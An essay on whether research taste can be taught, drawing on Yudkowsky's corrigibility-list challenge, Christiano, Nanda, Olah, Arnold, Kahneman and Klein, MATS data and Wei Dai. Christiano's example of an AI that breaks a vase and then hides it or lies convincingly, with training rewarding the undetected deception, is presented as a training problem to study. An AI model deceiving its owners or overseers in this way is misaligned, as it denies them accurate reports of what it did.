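The top-rated comment on the 2022 list said many other people could have written one like it. Some readers asked Yudkowsky why he hadn't challenged them to try. He answered in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022) that he didn't really believe in such tests and would himself fail many that other people built around things they found easy. He set one anyway, saying he might be pleasantly surprised.

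The task was to list principles for corrigibility, the property of an AI that stays open to correction and doesn't resist being switched off. Yudkowsky was writing his own list, about 2,000 words, in an afternoon as part of an online novel. He invited readers to do better before he published it a day or so later. He believed he had invented all but two of the known principles of this kind.

One entrant wrote 15 principles in about 40 minutes. They included tripwires that penalise the AI for interfering with unrelated parts of its surroundings, and small, fast external systems to watch for odd behaviour. One reply called the list the best so far. Another warned that an AI designed to want not to exist, as one principle proposed, might destroy the world so that nobody could rebuild it.

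Another entrant spent two or three hours on a list of ways to make an AI fail safely. The entrant proposed that the AI stop and report an error at the first sign of trouble, and avoid affecting or even reasoning about anything outside a small region of space and time. The entrant admitted that such a system probably wouldn't do anything useful at first, and wasn't sure that Yudkowsky meant anything coherent by "corrigibility". Readers seem to have found some of the contributions valuable, since *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* (2023) later expanded one of them for a wider audience.

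A reader reposted Yudkowsky's own list as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, after the fictional world in his novel. Its summary has 14 principles, and these two entries had already covered several of them, such as settling for an adequate solution instead of the best one and thinking in terms that humans can follow. Neither entry has an equivalent of his warning against building an AI that explicitly maximises people's true values. A single error that reversed the sign of its goal would make such an AI minimise them.

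The test couldn't settle whether others have the ability in point 41. Yudkowsky chose the topic, gave examples of the principles he wanted and had already published some of his ideas, so nobody was working unprompted. He also set no rule for deciding which list was better. If Coral is right that people without the skill can't recognise it, Yudkowsky's verdict would convince only those who already trusted his judgement.

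Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose idea had guided the 2013 workshop, predicted that the result would "come down to a question of taste". He saw the dispute over the original list in much the same way. He didn't think a list of principles was a useful approach to corrigibility, so he wrote instead about why corrigible behaviour might form a natural category.

Suppose an AI breaks a valuable vase while cleaning someone's house. It could tell the owner, clean up without mentioning it, try feebly to hide the damage, or buy a matching vase and lie convincingly. The owner would rate each of the first three options lower than the one before, but would give the last one top marks because they would never find out what happened. The behaviours that earn high marks fall into two groups, honest ones and successful deceptions, with lower-scoring behaviours in between. Christiano thought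 that people trying to train corrigible systems should focus on this gap.

Yudkowsky's test left out the choice of what to work on, as did the mathematics competitions he criticised in 2009. Christiano got around this by changing the question. One reader said Christiano's comment gave a better intuition for why corrigibility might be natural than anything else they had read. Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky would see it differently, and that it would be hard to know who was right "until the dust settles".

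## Can research taste be trained?

Neel Nanda thinks research taste can be trained. He studies how neural networks produce their answers, a field called mechanistic interpretability, and often mentors new researchers. In *My Research Process* (2025) he writes that taste is "largely learned", although talent plays an important role.

Nanda uses "taste" more broadly than most, to cover every research decision that has no obvious right answer, such as whether an odd result is worth pursuing or which of two experiments would settle a question. Choosing a problem, which interested Yudkowsky most, is only one of these decisions, so Nanda could be right that people learn most of their taste even if they rarely learn to choose good problems. He thinks getting better at one kind of decision often helps with the others, but warns that taste often transfers poorly between fields.

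### Why taste takes so long to learn

Nanda compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network, which starts with bad guesses and improves as it sees more examples. Researchers, however, see few examples. They may learn within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but feedback on their choice of problem is much slower, and a project may succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to that choice.

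A mentor can supply many more examples. Nanda advises a student who can't decide between two experiments to predict the mentor's answer, and the reasons for it, before asking. If the prediction is wrong, the student tries to find out what the mentor knew or noticed. The student then restates the argument in their own words and asks what is missing. Nanda calls this one of his most effective ways of learning from people.

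Yudkowsky also taught Marcello by correcting him, but Nanda's student has to commit to an answer first. Committing makes it harder for the student to believe, after the correction, that they knew it all along. It also gives the mentor a specific mistake to explain, which is easier than explaining good judgement in general.

### Ten ideas, ten ratings

The machine learning researcher Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, defines taste more narrowly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems. He said in the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad* that taste is probably the hardest research skill to develop. His exercises are mostly ways to get more feedback, even if it is less reliable.

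In one exercise, a student lists research ideas, and a mentor they respect rates each from 1 to 10. The student thinks over the ratings, and then the two discuss the ideas they still disagree about. Going through ten ideas this way might take an hour, while testing them all would take more than three years at four months a project.

The mentor's rating is only an opinion, though, and Olah quotes two researchers who distrust mentors' opinions. Christian Szegedy said that most of his research errors came from listening to mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas everybody called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov advised junior researchers not to listen to established ones at all. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's comment but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and got nowhere are less likely to be giving advice.

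Learning to predict a good mentor probably helps a beginner more than it hurts, but the beginner will also pick up the mentor's blind spots. Another of Olah's exercises partly avoids this. Researchers have far more ideas than they can try, so someone else eventually publishes a paper on one of them. The student can then compare the results with what they had expected.

Olah thinks exercises like these helped him and "the occasional person" he mentored or managed, and adds that he is hardly an expert. Neither he nor Nanda reports testing whether students who use these methods choose better problems than students who don't.

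### Physics puzzles and wasted steps

Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong website, wanted exercises with answers that people could check. His larger aim, stated in *Rationality Research Report*, is to help people do challenging research faster. In *Exercise: Solve "Thinking Physics"* (2023), he uses a textbook whose multiple-choice questions come before the theory. People work on a puzzle for about 20 minutes alone and 20 minutes with a partner, and write down how likely they think each answer is. After checking the answer, they spend another 20 minutes discussing how they could have solved the problem better.

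One puzzle is what happens to the hole in a metal ring when the ring gets hotter. The hole grows, because heating enlarges the whole ring, like an enlarged photograph, though many people first think that the metal expands inwards and the hole shrinks. A reader who tried the puzzle at first leaned towards a smaller hole, then imagined a very thin ring and gave the right answer a probability of 80%. Looking back, the reader noticed a missed shortcut. They had thought of taking the ring apart, but dropped the idea before asking what would happen if they heated the pieces and put them back together.

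Arnold spent two weeks on these puzzles and thinks he became significantly better at them. He got four out of five questions right on his final test. He gives no score from before the training, and five questions are too few to show much. Someone who could solve 95% of such puzzles, which was his goal, would have about a 20% chance of getting exactly four out of five, compared with about 26% for someone who could solve only 60%.

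Arnold developed the review stage further in *The "Think It Faster" Exercise* (2024), taking the idea from Yudkowsky, who had described asking himself, "How could I have thought that faster?" The exercise works like this:

- List the steps you actually took to solve the problem.
- List the fewest steps that an impossibly intelligent person might need.
- Cut wasted steps from your own list, and add steps to the short one until it no longer seems like magic.
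- Work out which skills or principles would have taken you down the shorter route.
- Choose a problem you expect to face in the next week, and plan how to use what you learned.

Arnold tried this after he spent three days designing an editing tool and a colleague then produced something much better in 20 minutes. Among other things, he concluded that he should have started with the simplest design. But he admits that such a lesson is harder to use in time than to find. On another project, he noted that he should try the simple thing first, and the next day he forgot to.

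His evidence that the exercise works is mostly his own impression that it saves him time, and he concedes in a comment that this "isn't an ironclad feedbackloop". He once asked Yudkowsky for more detail about how he used the skill. Yudkowsky had apparently been using this technique for examining his own thinking for so long that it had become tacit knowledge, and he couldn't easily break it into steps.

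### When is a hunch worth trusting?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied experts, such as firefighters, who rely on it successfully. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agree that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory, and the expert gets the answer from that pattern.

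People can develop sound intuitions only if their environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and they have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has this skill. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Nanda has noticed that people doing research also generally become confident in their intuitions long before those intuitions are correct.

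Kahneman and Klein also describe a case in which researchers put an intuition into words. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot babies with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some weren't in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After confirming this with nurses at another hospital, the researchers turned the findings into a course that spread widely in the profession. Unlike Yudkowsky's example of dice, this case supports his hope that watching the best practitioners can make a skill easier to teach.

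The nurses, however, had seen many sick babies and eventually found out which were infected. Experimental AI research offers some of the same advantages. A researcher can predict that switching off one part of a model will change its answers, run the test and know the result that day. Someone who proposes principles for keeping a superintelligent AI open to correction has no such system to try them on. Even ideas that work well on current models may fail on much more capable ones, so the cues researchers learn today may not stay reliable. According to a comment in *Eli's shortform feed*, a LessWrong thread, some researchers consider the lack of good feedback the central fact about alignment research.

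Theoretical work does get some feedback. Mathematicians can check a proof, and Kahneman and Klein cite a review that lists mathematics among the fields where real expertise develops. So a theorist can learn which approaches tend to produce proofs. Learning which theorems will help make a powerful AI safe is much harder. Experimenters have this problem too, since an experiment can work perfectly and still be irrelevant to safety, but they get many more chances to practise the rest of the job.

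Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his hunches come true. Fashion could have a similar effect in research. If a respected researcher calls a topic promising, students may take it up and cite one another's papers, and the topic will look promising whether or not it is. A mentor whose predictions come true this way would be a poor source of the extra examples that Nanda recommends.

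### What a fellowship can count

More than 150 papers have come out of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. In its call for applicants for the 12-week summer 2026 session, MATS reported that it had trained more than 450 researchers, whose work had been cited more than 7,800 times. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% were working directly in AI safety or security, and 10% had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active.

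The jobs show that employers found many alumni useful, and the papers show that fellows could complete research that others wanted to cite. Neither shows how well the fellows choose problems, because a mentor or manager may have chosen them. Some fellows may also have had good taste when they arrived. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned and apparently machine-written analysis of the programme's data, reports about 2,200 applicants and roughly 120 offers for summer 2026. The application process included a test of research taste.

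Mentors' ratings of their fellows don't isolate taste either. The same analysis found that a single measure of overall quality accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in these ratings. A mentor impressed by a fellow's technical work may therefore also give high marks for everything else.

A companion analysis covers a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common single answer, but credentials and contacts together received 75 mentions. People who had done well were probably more likely to respond.

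MATS acknowledges this gap in a 2026 advertisement for an impact analyst, where it calls its understanding of its own impact "still more qualitative than it should be". It wants the analyst to estimate how much difference the programme makes, not just count what its alumni achieve.

The waiting list, which had about 63 people on it in summer 2026, would be a good place to start. Those near the top were presumably almost as promising as the last people to get offers. A year later, MATS could ask both groups to propose research projects, and have experts rate the proposals without knowing who had attended. This would still measure taste by expert opinion, but it would partly separate the effects of training and selection.

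### Wei Dai's unexplained intuitions

Wei Dai has a better claim to good research taste than most people. In 1998 he published b-money, one of the first designs for a cryptocurrency, years before Bitcoin. He also says he was the first to argue for pausing AI development because making AI safe is technically difficult. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025), he tries to work out where his judgement about problems came from, so that he can reproduce it in others.

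Dai considers himself smart but not world-class, and remembers meeting many stronger researchers in cryptography. He thought he stood out for his unusual sense of which problems and approaches were important. He couldn't explain it by experience, because he kept moving between fields and was often a newcomer. Feedback probably doesn't explain it either, since other people ignored several of his ideas for a decade or two. He doesn't rule out luck, which is hard to exclude when someone looks back on a few great successes.

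One reader asked Dai what he had seen that others missed. He replied that most people working on digital payments were trying to connect them to the banking system. He had realised that money is a way of keeping track of what society owes each person, so a public database could do the job. Anyone can now understand this idea in a minute, but the explanation doesn't show why it occurred to him, so it doesn't pass on what Yudkowsky calls the generator of the idea.

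While writing the post, Dai thought of an answer he calls plausible. He may have had no special intuition, only good general reasoning with less overconfidence and less pressure from employers than usual. Cryptography had taught him to search his own proposals for flaws, because other people would quickly find any he missed, and those flaws are "hard to deny once pointed out". He became financially independent in his late twenties, which left him free to think about whatever he liked.

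If this is right, Dai's judgement did come partly from feedback, but the feedback taught him to reject bad ideas rather than recognise good ones. That fits Yudkowsky's view that avoiding failure is easier to teach than brilliance, and that the methods for avoiding failure carry over between fields. It also shows that theorists can get quick feedback from critics if they all agree on what counts as a flaw. Alignment researchers often can't agree on this, as the responses to Yudkowsky's list of lethal problems showed.

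Dai still doesn't know what to advise. Few people can spend years in cryptography or retire early, and he isn't sure the same experience would make others as sceptical of their own ideas.

### Learning without an explanation

Today's AI systems learn from examples and feedback, so programmers don't need to write down the wordless parts of thought that interested Yudkowsky. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946, about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Finding the proof meant choosing among approaches, so the model has some taste in Nanda's broad sense. But Erdős, not the model, had chosen the problem. *Reinforcement learning agency and taste* argues that models have improved steadily at proofs and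 programming but have lagged on long-term research taste.

Even a simple formula can pick up a skill from a teacher who can't explain it. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, and the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. People are inconsistent, whereas a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores. A student who learns from a mentor's ratings might likewise avoid some of the mentor's random errors, though not the blind spots that affect every rating.

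So a student can start learning taste before a mentor has put it into words, and Nanda and Olah are sensible to look for more examples and quicker feedback. But AI models can learn from far more examples than any student can, and their success doesn't produce a written account of the skill. Each new student also has to learn from the beginning, whereas OpenAI can copy a trained model.
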